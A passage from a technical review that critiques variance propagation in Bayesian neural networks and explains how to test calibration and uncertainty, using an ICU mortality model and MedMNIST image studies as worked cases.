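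Some published variances are impossible for probabilities. On MNIST images with little noise, Dera and colleagues report an average predictive variance of about 2.4 for first-order VDP and 1.8 for the unscented version. With strong adversarial noise, meaning changes designed to mislead the network, both averages are 5 or more. But the variances of all ten class probabilities cannot add up to more than 0.9. The unscented figure is especially odd because that version calculates variance from a set of points, and the variance of points between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. Either that version still used the tangent at the softmax, or the plots show some other quantity, such as the variance of the scores.

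A large propagated variance is therefore a score, and its square root is not the standard deviation of a risk. If it were, a risk of 0.5 with a variance of 6.25 would have a 95% interval from −4.4 to 5.4. Building the interval on the logit and passing its two ends through the sigmoid is safer because it keeps them between 0 and 1. For a logit with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, this gives an interval from 0.02 to 0.98.

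### The softmax covariance has no inverse

The Jacobian of the softmax is J = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. Multiplying J by a vector of ones, written **1**, gives p_i − p_i(p_1 + p_2 + …) in row i. This is zero because the probabilities add up to one. J is symmetric, so

Σ_y **1** = J Σ_f Jᵀ **1** = 0

The output covariance Σ_y is therefore singular, whatever the covariance of the scores, and the log determinant in the Gaussian loss is minus infinity.

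In *PremiUm-CNN*, Dera and colleagues print the loss with the full determinant and inverse, and their text mentions no correction. Angelini and colleagues keep only the diagonal. (Their diagonal formula has a plus sign before the squared-error term, which would reward errors. This is presumably a misprint, since the full version just above it has a minus.)

With two outcomes, it is easy to see what each repair does. Let v be the propagated variance of the risk and e the prediction error. The covariance matrix has v on the diagonal and −v elsewhere. Adding a small constant c to the diagonal gives a loss per patient, apart from terms that do not depend on v, of

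½ log(2v + c) + e²/(2v + c)

Keeping only the variances gives

log v + e²/v

When c is tiny, the second loss is twice the first, plus a constant. The diagonal form therefore counts every patient twice relative to the KL term, which has the same effect as setting β to 0.5. At extreme risks, c can also be much larger than v. For example, at a risk of 0.01 and a logit variance of 1, v is only about 0.0001, so a c of 0.001 would be about ten times as large.

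### What the Gaussian loss teaches the variance

For a fixed prediction, the Gaussian loss is lowest when the propagated variance equals the average squared error. If a share r of patients with the same inputs die and the model predicts p, that average is r(1 − r) + (p − r)². The first term is the aleatoric variance, and the second is the squared error of the predicted risk.

VDP can reach this target only by widening the weight distributions. For a correct prediction the target is p(1 − p), which under the tangent rule requires a logit variance of 1/(p(1 − p)). This variance is 4 at a risk of 0.5 and 13.6 at a risk of 0.08, both well outside the range where the tangent is accurate. At 0.5, the propagated variance would be 0.25 and the exact one 0.099. At 0.08, the average risk over a normally distributed logit would be 0.28, but the network would still output 0.08. The KL term and the use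 of the same weights for all patients keep a real network from matching the target for everyone, but the loss still pushes the weights toward values where the propagation is least reliable.

Confident mistakes add to this pressure. If a network predicts a 0.99 risk of death with a logit variance of 1, and the patient survives, the squared-error term is about 5,000, whereas the ordinary log loss would be 4.6. Raising the logit variance to 100 would cut the squared-error term to 50. Clinical records contain many outcomes that no model could have predicted, so training on them probably favours wide weight distributions.

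### Dropping the covariances

The versions that require less computation because they propagate only variances introduce another error. Suppose two units both copy the same uncertain input, which has variance 1. Their sum has a variance of 4 and their difference a variance of 0, but without the covariance, the calculation gives 2 for both. The error grows with the number of units. If 94 units all copied the input, the calculated standard deviation of their sum would be just over a tenth of its true value. This is an extreme case, since real units share only part of their uncertainty. Angelini and colleagues acknowledge that their variances become less accurate because later layers need the covariances of earlier ones.

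In *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) trained a large network with dropout to label every pixel of street photographs with one of 11 classes. They compared variances propagated without covariances against those from 50 passes of Monte Carlo dropout. The propagated variances were much lower, and the mean absolute difference was 93.7% of the average sampled variance. If they were too low by that proportion everywhere, intervals built from them would be about a quarter of the right width. They attribute the gap to the long distance between the last dropout layer and the output.

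Results on small regression problems look far better. Wu and colleagues trained networks with and without covariances on nine datasets, and the average log-likelihood on held-out data never differed by more than 0.07 per record. When Thompson and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight datasets, the networks without covariances did better, with an average rank of 2.75 among eight methods, against 4.13 for those with covariances.

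These results are compatible because the methods differ. Postels and colleagues changed only the prediction step of a trained network, while the regression networks used the same approximation in training and prediction. The regression networks also learned a noise variance for each record, which can make up for a propagated variance that is too small. A good likelihood on held-out data therefore does not show that the epistemic variance is right.

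### Better rules against sampled answers

*An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* measured errors in approximating the covariance between the outputs of two ReLU units. Their inputs each had variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5 and means between −5 and 5. The true covariance lies between 0 and 0.5. The approximation by Wu and colleagues was off by up to 0.116. The tangent rule does worse, with an error of about 0.35 when both means are just above zero. The paper's method, CovProp, was off by at most 0.020 with one term of its series and 0.0004 with four. Its first term multiplies the input covariance by each input's probability of being positive, whereas the tangent rule multiplies it by a slope of either 0 or 1 for each input.

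The paper also reports tests on whole networks with fixed weights and noisy inputs. Each test compared the propagated variances with variances estimated from 75,000 samples, and was repeated 200 times. In a network trained on MNIST, the sampled variance of each class score was on average 0.1% to 0.9% larger than the propagated variance. It was 38% to 73% larger than the variance given by an older method that approximates the network with linear pieces.

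Random weights make it harder to propagate variance accurately. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* compared several propagation rules against Monte Carlo predictions for Bayesian networks trained on two regression datasets. Exact moment matching came closest but had some error even with one hidden layer, because the product of a normally distributed weight and a normally distributed input is not normal.

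Training with more accurate covariances has so far improved results only a little. In regression tests on nine datasets, CovProp raised the held-out log-likelihood by at most 0.08 over the method of Wu and colleagues, and was slightly worse on one dataset. The CovProp paper suggests that the older approximation may already be good enough in such cases, or that the mean-field assumption limits the benefit.

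The predicted distribution can be wrong even when its mean and variance are correct. Thompson and colleagues applied several propagation methods to the same trained networks and measured the total variation distance from Monte Carlo predictions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For layers of 128 units, the method of Wu and colleagues had an average distance of 0.017 and a distance of 0.064 for the worst input. The worst failures occurred where training data were scarce. In a test on a sine curve with a gap in the training inputs, moment propagation agreed with sampling near the data but understated the uncertainty in the gap.

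Sampling can also be an unreliable reference for very rare events, although it is fine for checking means and variances. In a model of car insurance claims, Thompson and colleagues found that an estimate from 1,000 samples understated the probability of a claim above 80,000 euros by a factor of 100 million for high-risk drivers. They needed 100 billion samples to match their exact calculation.

### Ranking cases with a wrong variance

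Propagated variances can be on the wrong scale and still rank cases in the right order. When Postels and colleagues sorted pixels by uncertainty, the error rate rose in much the same way for the propagated variances as for the sampled ones, despite the 93.7% difference in size. When they retrained the network without pedestrians or cyclists, those two classes showed the largest relative increase in propagated uncertainty.

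Wieczorek and colleagues tested the tangent rule's effect on ranking more directly, by changing one part of their method at a time. Across six benchmarks, the full method could answer an average of 28.7% of cases with a 1% error rate. Using tangents at the activation functions reduced this only to 28.2%, but the average gap between the method's confidence and its accuracy rose from 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, so the tangents harmed calibration more than ranking.

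Linearising the normalisation layers as well did more harm. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) does this and reports generally better predictive densities than sampling on regression data. In Wieczorek and colleagues' tests, however, its method could answer only 25.7% of cases. The method rescales all its variances by one constant before the output, which cannot correct their order.

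The tangent approximation at the output can also reverse the ranking of patients by uncertainty. Suppose one patient's logit has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and another's has mean −4 and standard deviation 2. The approximation gives the first patient about 12 times the variance of the second (0.016 against 0.0012), but the exact variances are 0.014 and 0.016, so the second patient's risk is slightly more uncertain. Ranking by propagated variance is therefore least reliable for patients with a low predicted risk and an unusually wide logit distribution, who may be the ones a hospital most wants to find.

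The remaining advantages of propagation are speed and repeatability. On small regression problems, Postels and colleagues' method took 0.06 seconds with full covariances, while 10,000 passes of Monte Carlo dropout took 3 to 5 seconds. Propagation therefore takes about as long as 120 to 180 sampled passes, and saves time only for users who want more samples than that. Sampling a network as small as the mortality model is fast anyway, so its developers could easily check the propagated variances against sampled ones.

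## How to test whether an uncertainty score is calibrated

Comparing propagated variances with sampled ones checks the arithmetic, but testing whether a network's risks and intervals match what happens to patients requires recorded outcomes. Suppose 800 of 10,000 intensive care patients (8%) die. The death rate is 2% in a low-risk group of 8,000, 20% in a medium-risk group of 1,500 and 68% in a high-risk group of 500.

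### Predicted risks against death rates

The table compares three models for these patients. The first predicts a risk of 8% for everyone, and the second predicts the death rate of each patient's group. The third was trained on all 800 patients who died but only 800 of the 9,200 survivors, a common way to compensate for a rare outcome. Discarding the other survivors multiplied the odds of death in the training data by 11.5, so this model predicts risks of 19%, 74% and 96% for the three groups.

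| Model | Average predicted risk | Observed/expected deaths | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% for everyone | 8% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.074 | 0.279 |
| Group death rates | 8% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.051 | 0.185 |
| Equal deaths and survivors | 31% | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.122 | 0.416 |

Calibration-in-the-large compares the number of observed events with the number expected, which is the sum of the predicted risks. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a model of ovarian cancer risk. Among 894 women with a tumour, the model ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

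The calibration intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predictions:

log-odds of death = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The intercept is the estimate of a when b is fixed at 1. A positive value means the model underestimates risk, and a negative value means it overestimates risk. For the model trained on equal numbers, a is −log 11.5, or −2.44. Not all papers interpret the sign this way; *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* takes a positive intercept to mean overestimation.

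The slope is the value of b when the regression estimates both a and b. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, 12.5% of patients with a predicted risk of 2% die, as do 87.5% of those with a predicted risk of 98%. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a heart disease model that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme.

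A model can have a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 but still be wrong at some risk levels, because its errors can cancel out. A smoothed calibration curve plots the observed death rate against the predicted risk without dividing patients into groups, so it can show that a model is right at 5% and 50% but wrong at 20%. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average distance between the curve and perfect calibration. The 2019 paper suggests at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without for a precise curve. At 8% mortality, a dataset needs about 2,500 patients to include 200 deaths.

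The Brier score and log loss measure calibration and discrimination together. With y equal to 1 for a death and 0 for a survival,

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Log loss = average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper, so only the true probabilities give the best expected score. They differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Predicting a 99.9% risk of death for a patient who survives adds almost 1 to the Brier sum but 6.9 to the log loss sum.

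A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even the useless 8% model's score of 0.074 looks excellent beside the 0.25 that a model gets by giving everyone a risk of 50%. The scaled Brier score uses a model that predicts the average risk for everyone as the baseline. It is calculated by dividing the model's score by the baseline's and subtracting the result from 1. It is 0.31 for the group death rates and −0.65 for the model trained on equal numbers, which ranks patients well but gives worse probabilities than the baseline.

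Models used in practice can also rank patients well but estimate their risks wrongly. The 2019 paper cites a comparison of two models of cardiovascular risk in 2 million British patients. Their AUROCs were 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUROC overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

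### Binned error when deaths are rare

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts patients into K bins by predicted risk and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_k (n_k/N) × |o_k − p_k|

Here n_k is the number of patients in bin k, N is the total number of patients, o_k is the bin's death rate and p_k is its average predicted risk. The 8% model puts everyone in one bin, where o_k and p_k are both 8%, so its ECE is zero.

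Many machine learning researchers bin patients by confidence, the probability of the predicted class, rather than by predicted risk, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A 2% risk of death then counts as 98% confidence in survival. Patients with risks of 32% and 68% both have 68% confidence, so they end up in the same bin, where errors in opposite directions can cancel.

Small bins make ECE too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts a risk of death very close to 8% for each of 1,000 patients. With ten equal bins, each bin has 100 patients and should have about eight deaths, but chance often makes the number five or eleven. ECE averages the absolute deviations, so they don't cancel. The model's true calibration error is zero, but its ECE would average about 0.007 with one bin, 0.015 with five, 0.021 with ten and 0.030 with twenty. This excess grows roughly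 with the square root of K/N, so ECEs from papers with different numbers of bins or patients are not comparable.

Wide bins can hide miscalibration because overestimates and underestimates cancel within a bin. If the bins are 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, most intensive care patients fall into the lowest one. Suppose half of the patients in that bin have a predicted risk of 2% and a death rate of 6%, while the other half have a predicted risk of 8% and a death rate of 4%. The bin's average predicted risk and death rate are both 5%, so it adds nothing to the ECE even though the model ranks the two halves backwards. Splitting the bin at 5% would reveal an error of 0.04 in each half.

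ECE also measures absolute differences in risk, so serious errors look small when the outcome is rare. In the example, halving every correct risk gives an ECE of only 0.04, even though twice as many patients die as the model predicts.

### Ranking errors

An error-ranking test needs a definition of an error, usually an incorrect predicted class. The AUROC for error detection is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. This differs from the AUROC for predicting death, although papers may call both "AUROC".

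The next table uses the model that predicts group death rates, with a cut-off of 50%. It also splits the medium-risk patients by whether they are on dialysis, which is not one of the model's inputs. The uncertainty score is an arbitrary number.

| Patients | Number | Predicted risk | Death rate | Wrong predictions | p(1 − p) | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.4 |
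| Medium risk, no dialysis | 1,200 | 20% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.16 | 3.1 |
| Medium risk, dialysis | 300 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0.16 | 3.1 |
| High risk | 500 | 68% | 68% | 32% | 0.22 | 6.0 |

The score detects errors with an AUROC of 0.80. It averages 3.2 for wrong predictions and 0.9 for correct ones, so it would also pass the comparison of averages that Epifano and colleagues used. But its values can't be probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, or variances of a risk, which cannot exceed 0.25. Ranking the patients by p(1 − p) gives the same order, so a Bayesian network's uncertainty score must outperform p(1 − p) to show that the weight distribution adds anything.

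The dialysis patients show that a model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for a subgroup. The model's ECE is zero because the 1,500 medium-risk patients have an average death rate of 20%, exactly as predicted. Yet the predicted risk is far too low for those on dialysis and too high for the rest. If dialysis is not an input, a distribution over the weights cannot reveal these errors either.

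Van Calster and colleagues define "strong" calibration as calibration for every combination of inputs and consider it unachievable in practice. They suggest separate calibration plots for subgroups as a partial check. The malnutrition study did this for a model already in use, comparing calibration by race, gender, hospital, hospital type and insurance type.

Selective prediction is a more practical test of error ranking. It refers the most uncertain patients to a doctor and measures accuracy on the rest. In the example, accuracy is 93.8% if the model answers for everyone, 95.2% after it refers the high-risk group and 98.0% after it also refers the medium-risk group. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the usual summary, a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of cases answered. ("Coverage" here has nothing to do with intervals.)

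Accuracy is a poor guide when deaths are rare, because predicting survival for everyone is 92% accurate. Once the model has referred the high-risk group, it predicts survival for all 9,500 remaining patients and misses all 460 deaths among them, even though its accuracy has risen. A useful curve would also show the number of missed deaths.

### Intervals and survival curves

For a continuous outcome such as length of stay, coverage means little without the width of the intervals, because an interval from zero days to ten years would cover nearly everyone. If two models both have 95% coverage, the one with narrower intervals is more informative. Coverage is also an average across patients, so overall coverage of 95% could mean 99% for four-fifths of patients and only 79% for the rest.

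Survival models predict a curve S(t), the probability that a patient is still alive at time t. *Efficient Training of Probabilistic Neural Networks for Survival Analysis* (Lillelund, Magris and Pedersen, 2024) uses two tests for such curves besides the ICI.

Distribution calibration, or D-calibration, uses the survival probability a model predicted for each patient at the time they died. If the predicted survival curves are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of the patients die before their predicted median survival time. A chi-squared test checks whether the spread is even, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass. A model that gives every patient the survival curve of the whole population would also pass, even though it doesn't distinguish between patients.

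Coverage calibration, or C-calibration, tests the credible intervals around the curve, which come from the distribution over weights. It again uses a chi-squared test, this time to compare the intervals' stated levels, from 10% to 90%, with their observed coverage.

D-calibration, which tests the predicted survival curves, and C-calibration, which tests the intervals around them, can disagree. On records of 8,873 seriously ill hospital patients, Lillelund and colleagues' variational network failed D-calibration with a p-value of 0.000 but passed C-calibration with 0.977. All 24 combinations of model and dataset in the study passed C-calibration, with no p-value below 0.48, so the test may be too weak to detect poor intervals. Van Calster and colleagues warn that calibration tests in general can miss serious errors in a small sample and give significant results for trivial errors in a very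 large one.

### Testing epistemic variance indirectly

Whether a patient dies or survives cannot show whether the model's epistemic variance for that patient was correct. The correct variance also depends on the prior and the network's design, so two sensible models can give different variances for the same patient and both be correct. Researchers therefore test whether the variance changes as expected instead of checking its value for each patient.

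**Unfamiliar patients.** Epistemic variance should be higher for patients unlike those in the training data, such as newborns when the model was trained on adults. The usual test is how well the variance separates the two groups, measured by AUROC. Like error ranking, this ignores the scale of the variance. A simple measure of distance from the training data might separate the groups just as well.

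Training the same network on a quarter of the records should roughly double the epistemic standard deviation. This test is particularly useful for VDP, whose loss can keep the predictive variance large even as records accumulate. If the variance hardly changes with the size of the training set, it is probably mostly aleatoric.

Researchers add increasing amounts of noise to the inputs and check whether uncertainty rises as accuracy falls. But noisy measurements also make the outcome harder to predict, which increases aleatoric uncertainty. In VDP, the variance at the first layer also depends on the squared inputs, which random noise makes larger on average, so the computed variance could rise for that reason alone.

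**Retraining.** Training many networks on different samples of patients shows how much each patient's predicted risk depends on the sample. If the prediction varies by 10 percentage points between networks but each network's reported standard deviation is 2, the reported uncertainty is probably too small. Of these tests, only this one provides much information about the scale of the uncertainty, but even an exact posterior need not match the spread from retraining. In the earlier example with one weight and one measurement, the posterior standard deviation is 0.71. If the measurement were repeated with the same true weight, the posterior mean would vary with a standard deviation of only 0.5, because the prior pulls every estimate toward zero. This gap shrinks as data accumulate.

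Gillis and Trappenberg call calibration on data like the training set a weak predictor of behaviour under dataset shift, so a score that passes a test on familiar patients may still be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones. They recommend evaluating each method with several measures and comparing methods that use the same amount of computation, since part of the advantage of ensembles comes from extra training.

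### Unstable rankings

Even a sound measure can give an unreliable comparison if researchers compute it only once. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on five non-medical regression datasets. For each training size, they drew 50 training sets and tested every network on the same held-out records. Their main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score that adds up the squared gap between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value. The table gives the probability that Monte Carlo dropout has a better average CRPS than a deep ensemble.

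| Dataset | 30 records | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete strength | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

The better method changed with both the dataset and the amount of data. A single experiment may not show which method is better on average. With 50 synthetic records, dropout was almost certainly better on average, but it would have come out ahead in only 72% of new experiments. The coverage of intervals meant to contain 90% of cases also varied across training sets of 50 records, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points for dropout and 16.9 for SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to weights collected late in training.

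More training data does not always make the result of a single run more reliable. In *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), Zhan, Hu and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times at up to nine training sizes, from 10 to 2,000 records. On bicycle rentals in Seoul, single networks that predicted both a mean and a variance were least reliable at 100 records. At that size, one run's CRPS typically differed from the average of all runs by 93.6%, and only 5.9% of runs came within 10% of that average. On the robot arm data, these networks were least reliable at 500 records, with a typical error of 40.4%. Deep ensembles of such networks had similar peaks in error. Dropout was much steadier, with errors below 10% on the robot arm data and below 20% on the bicycle data. Bayes by Backprop was usually steady too, but on one protein dataset a few failed training runs raised its error to 560%.

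The likely cause is the Gaussian loss, which gives less weight to records with a large predicted variance, so the network may never learn to fit them. A modified loss that partly restores their weight removed most of the instability. In classification tests scored by the Brier score, the peaks did not appear. This is reassuring for ordinary mortality networks but less so for VDP, which applies a Gaussian loss even to yes/no outcomes. Neither study tested VDP, and both used small networks and far fewer records than large intensive care databases contain. Still, a single training run is weak evidence that one method has better uncertainty than another, especially for a rare disease.

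### What reporting guidance asks for

In the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) set out a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models. They ask researchers to name and justify every performance measure and to report results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. Researchers who rebalance the outcomes before training, as Epifano and colleagues did, should explain why and describe any later recalibration.

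Van Calster and colleagues' 2024 guidance has a shorter core list of measures and plots: AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, the distribution of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit. Net benefit is the share of all patients who are true positives minus a weighted share who are false positives. The treatment threshold sets the weight, so at a threshold of 10%, a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

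Neither list requires a test of the uncertainty attached to an individual prediction, so a study of a Bayesian network could follow both without checking the network's epistemic variance.

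## Evidence for density propagation on medical data

Four studies have tried VDP on medical data, one with intensive care records and three with images. Only Epifano and colleagues used their network in a hospital.

### A mortality model in use

They trained the Bayesian network and an ordinary one on the same 12 inputs from MIMIC-III and eICU, estimating missing values from the other inputs. For each network, an automated search chose the layer sizes, the training settings and a method for handling the rarity of deaths. The search maximised the positive likelihood ratio, the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. That ratio depends only on which patients the network predicts will die, so the search did not select for accurate risk estimates.

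In cross-validation on eICU, the Bayesian network had an AUROC of 0.88 and the ordinary network 0.89. Both networks reached 0.87 on the two databases combined. The gap on eICU was wider for the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how many of the patients flagged at each cut-off die. The Bayesian network scored 0.37 and the ordinary network 0.43.

Clinicians used the networks through a phone and web app, which showed a probability of death and, for the Bayesian network, a certainty score:

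certainty = 1 − F(σ²)

Here σ² is the patient's predictive variance and F(σ²) is the share of training patients whose variance was no higher. A certainty of 0.20 therefore means that 80% of training patients had the same or lower variance, not that the prediction has a 20% chance of being right. Half of the training patients score below 0.5 by construction, although the network classified 77% of patients correctly in cross-validation. The score uses only the order of the variances, so it would be the same if every variance were 100 times too large. This protects it from errors of scale, but it also means the score provides no interval whose coverage could be checked.

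The app went live in January 2021. Clinicians entered data for 59 patients by November of that year, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and for 25 more between January and May 2023. Epifano and colleagues had outcomes for only 43 of these 84 patients, 21 from the first group and 22 from the second. About 80% of the 21 died, and 36% of the 22. Clinicians recorded their own predictions before seeing the networks'.

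| Patients | Clinicians' accuracy | Bayesian network's accuracy | Ordinary network's accuracy | Bayesian network's AUROC | Ordinary network's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2023 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Combined | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Epifano and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian network matched the clinicians and the ordinary network did worse. In 2021 the Bayesian network was correct for 20 of 21 patients and the ordinary network for 19. The 95% intervals for accuracy are 77% to 99% and 71% to 97%, and predicting death for every patient would have been correct about 80% of the time. The 2023 accuracies cannot come from 22 patients, since 18 correct predictions would give 0.82 and 19 would give 0.86. They would fit 10 and 9 correct out of 12, again a difference of one patient. In both groups, the ordinary network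 ranked patients at least as well as the Bayesian one.

The certainty scores were significantly lower in 2021 than in the training set, but not in 2023. Epifano and colleagues take this as a sign that the score can detect dataset shift in small groups. It may, but two of the inputs, blood lactate and albumin, also differed significantly in 2021, so comparing the inputs would have shown the shift too. The 2023 patients were not much like the training set either. The paper reports no significant difference in their mortality, but if the true rate had been 8%, the chance of eight or more deaths among 22 patients would have been about 0.0002.

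The network was also less certain about the 2021 group, where it was more accurate. It made only one error in that group, too few to test whether it was less certain when wrong than when right. The claim of good calibration is therefore based on the training set, where correct predictions had a lower average variance. Epifano and colleagues also expect satisfactory calibration because they had 200,000 training records. But their training procedure changed the death rate, and having more records does not correct for that.

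### Correcting for discarded survivors

Suppose training keeps every patient who died but only a share s of the survivors, chosen at random. For patients with a true risk of p, Bayes' rule gives the death rate among those who remain:

q = p / (p + s(1 − p))

This is the risk that the network learns. In terms of odds,

q/(1 − q) = (1/s) × p/(1 − p)

so discarding survivors multiplies everyone's odds of death by 1/s. Solving for p gives the correction:

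p = sq / (1 − q + sq)

If mortality is 8% and survivors are undersampled to match the number of deaths, the fraction of survivors kept, s, is 8/92, or 0.087. An output of 0.50 then corresponds to a true risk of 0.0435/0.5435, or 0.08.

Weighting the deaths more heavily in the loss has the same effect as discarding survivors. The ordinary network was trained with a weight of 14.8 on each death, so its s is 1/14.8. The table shows corrected values for both cases, assuming that each network has learned q accurately.

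| Network's output | True risk, equal deaths and survivors | True risk, each death counted 14.8 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Epifano and colleagues describe no such correction, and they do not say what share of the survivors they kept for the Bayesian network, so a reader cannot apply the formula to its outputs. In an appendix they call the low share of death predictions that were correct "initially troublesome", trace it to the rebalancing and conclude that the networks perform as expected. The rebalancing explains the false alarms, but the network's output still cannot be read as a patient's probability of death.

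On the logit scale, the correction subtracts the same constant from every patient's score, so the AUROC stays the same, but the ranking by uncertainty can change. Under the tangent rule, the variance of the risk is [q(1 − q)]² times the logit variance. For example, a network trained on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome might give two patients outputs of 0.50 and 0.92, with the same logit variance. Before the correction, the first patient's risk appears to have more than 11 times the variance of the second's. The correction changes their risks to 0.08 and 0.50, which reverses the ratio. A certainty score computed without the correction could therefore mark the wrong patients as uncertain.

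The rebalancing probably helped the networks in the hospital. If only the death rate had changed, an output of 0.50 from a network trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivors would correspond to a risk of 0.80 in the 2021 group and 0.36 in the 2023 group. A network calibrated for 8% mortality would have given the same patients a risk of 0.08. Epifano and colleagues applied some form of rebalancing to both networks and attribute the networks' robustness partly to it.

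### Referring uncertain images

In *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging*, Ahmed, Dera and colleagues (2022) tested selective prediction by referring every image whose predictive variance exceeded a threshold. They trained an 18-layer VDP network and an ordinary network of the same design on three datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. PathMNIST has patches of colorectal tissue in nine classes, DermaMNIST has skin lesions in seven, and OrganAMNIST has slices of abdominal CT scans showing 11 organs. The table gives the results at the strictest fixed threshold for each dataset, on clean images and with random noise.

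| Images | Accuracy on all images | Share referred | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, clean | 84.3% | 50.3% | 96.8% |
| PathMNIST, medium noise | 65.4% | 74.2% | 97.4% |
| PathMNIST, high noise | 35.0% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| DermaMNIST, clean | 73.3% | 60.9% | 93.9% |
| DermaMNIST, medium noise | 68.3% | 64.8% | 90.2% |
| DermaMNIST, high noise | 63.4% | 79.0% | 77.7% |
| OrganAMNIST, clean | 90.2% | 46.0% | 99.7% |
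| OrganAMNIST, medium noise | 78.1% | 62.8% | 96.6% |
| OrganAMNIST, high noise | 42.5% | 89.8% | 79.7% |

On the clean PathMNIST images, the network made about 1,130 errors in 7,180 predictions, and the threshold referred about 1,020 of them. It also referred about 2,590 images that the network had classified correctly, which made up 72% of all referrals. Ahmed and colleagues had set the threshold at the median variance of correct predictions at the lowest noise level, so roughly half of the correct predictions were bound to exceed it. A looser threshold gave a better trade-off, referring 36.4% of the images and leaving an accuracy of 95.7%. They chose both thresholds from variance curves for the test images, so the results on new images may be somewhat worse.

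On clean images, predictions with higher variance are clearly more likely to be wrong, but a variance threshold that is safe on clean images may not be safe on noisy ones. On OrganAMNIST, the middle of the three thresholds left an error rate of 0.8% on clean images and 30.7% under high noise, even though referrals rose from 32% to 76%.

The size of the variance has no consistent meaning across the three datasets. The strictest threshold was 0.08 for DermaMNIST, 0.0008 for PathMNIST and 0.00000002 for OrganAMNIST. A probability cannot have a variance above 0.25, yet 35.6% of clean DermaMNIST images exceeded that dataset's loosest threshold of 1.00, and the median variance of wrong predictions reached 21.39 under one attack on OrganAMNIST. Like the impossible variances on MNIST, these values can be used only as scores.

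Attacks designed to mislead the network also made variance an unreliable guide to accuracy. The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. When Ahmed and colleagues increased the shift on PathMNIST from 0.005 to 0.01, accuracy fell from 48.8% to 21.0%, but median variance fell too, from 0.162 to 0.028. The share of images referred under the strictest threshold dropped from 69.0% to 56.8%, and the network classified only 31.2% of the remaining images correctly. Anyone monitoring the variance would have concluded that the images were getting easier. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the irregular pattern to the way such attacks search for a distortion. Under a stronger version of another attack, projected gradient descent, wrong predictions had a lower median variance than correct ones (0.44 against 0.65), which reversed the error ranking.

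A second network sets a separate threshold for each image by estimating the variance that a clean version of the image would have. On clean PathMNIST images, one of the method's two versions referred 20.3% and raised accuracy on the rest to 91.8%. Under a weaker projected gradient attack, however, both versions lowered accuracy on the remaining images, from 45.3% to 43.9% and 42.7%.

The study lacks an obvious baseline, referring the images with the lowest softmax probability. Ahmed and colleagues argue that softmax values are unsuitable because they are overconfident, and they plot the ordinary network's average softmax probability against its accuracy. On PathMNIST the gap was 13.4 percentage points at the lowest noise level and 80.0 at the highest. This is good evidence of poor calibration in the frequency sense, but a network can be overconfident about every image and still be least confident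 about the ones it gets wrong. To show that using the variance improves on the baseline, they would have had to refer the same proportion of images, 50.3%, by softmax probability and compare the accuracy on the rest. They did not do this for either network, so some or all of the rise from 84.3% to 96.8% might be achievable without a weight distribution.

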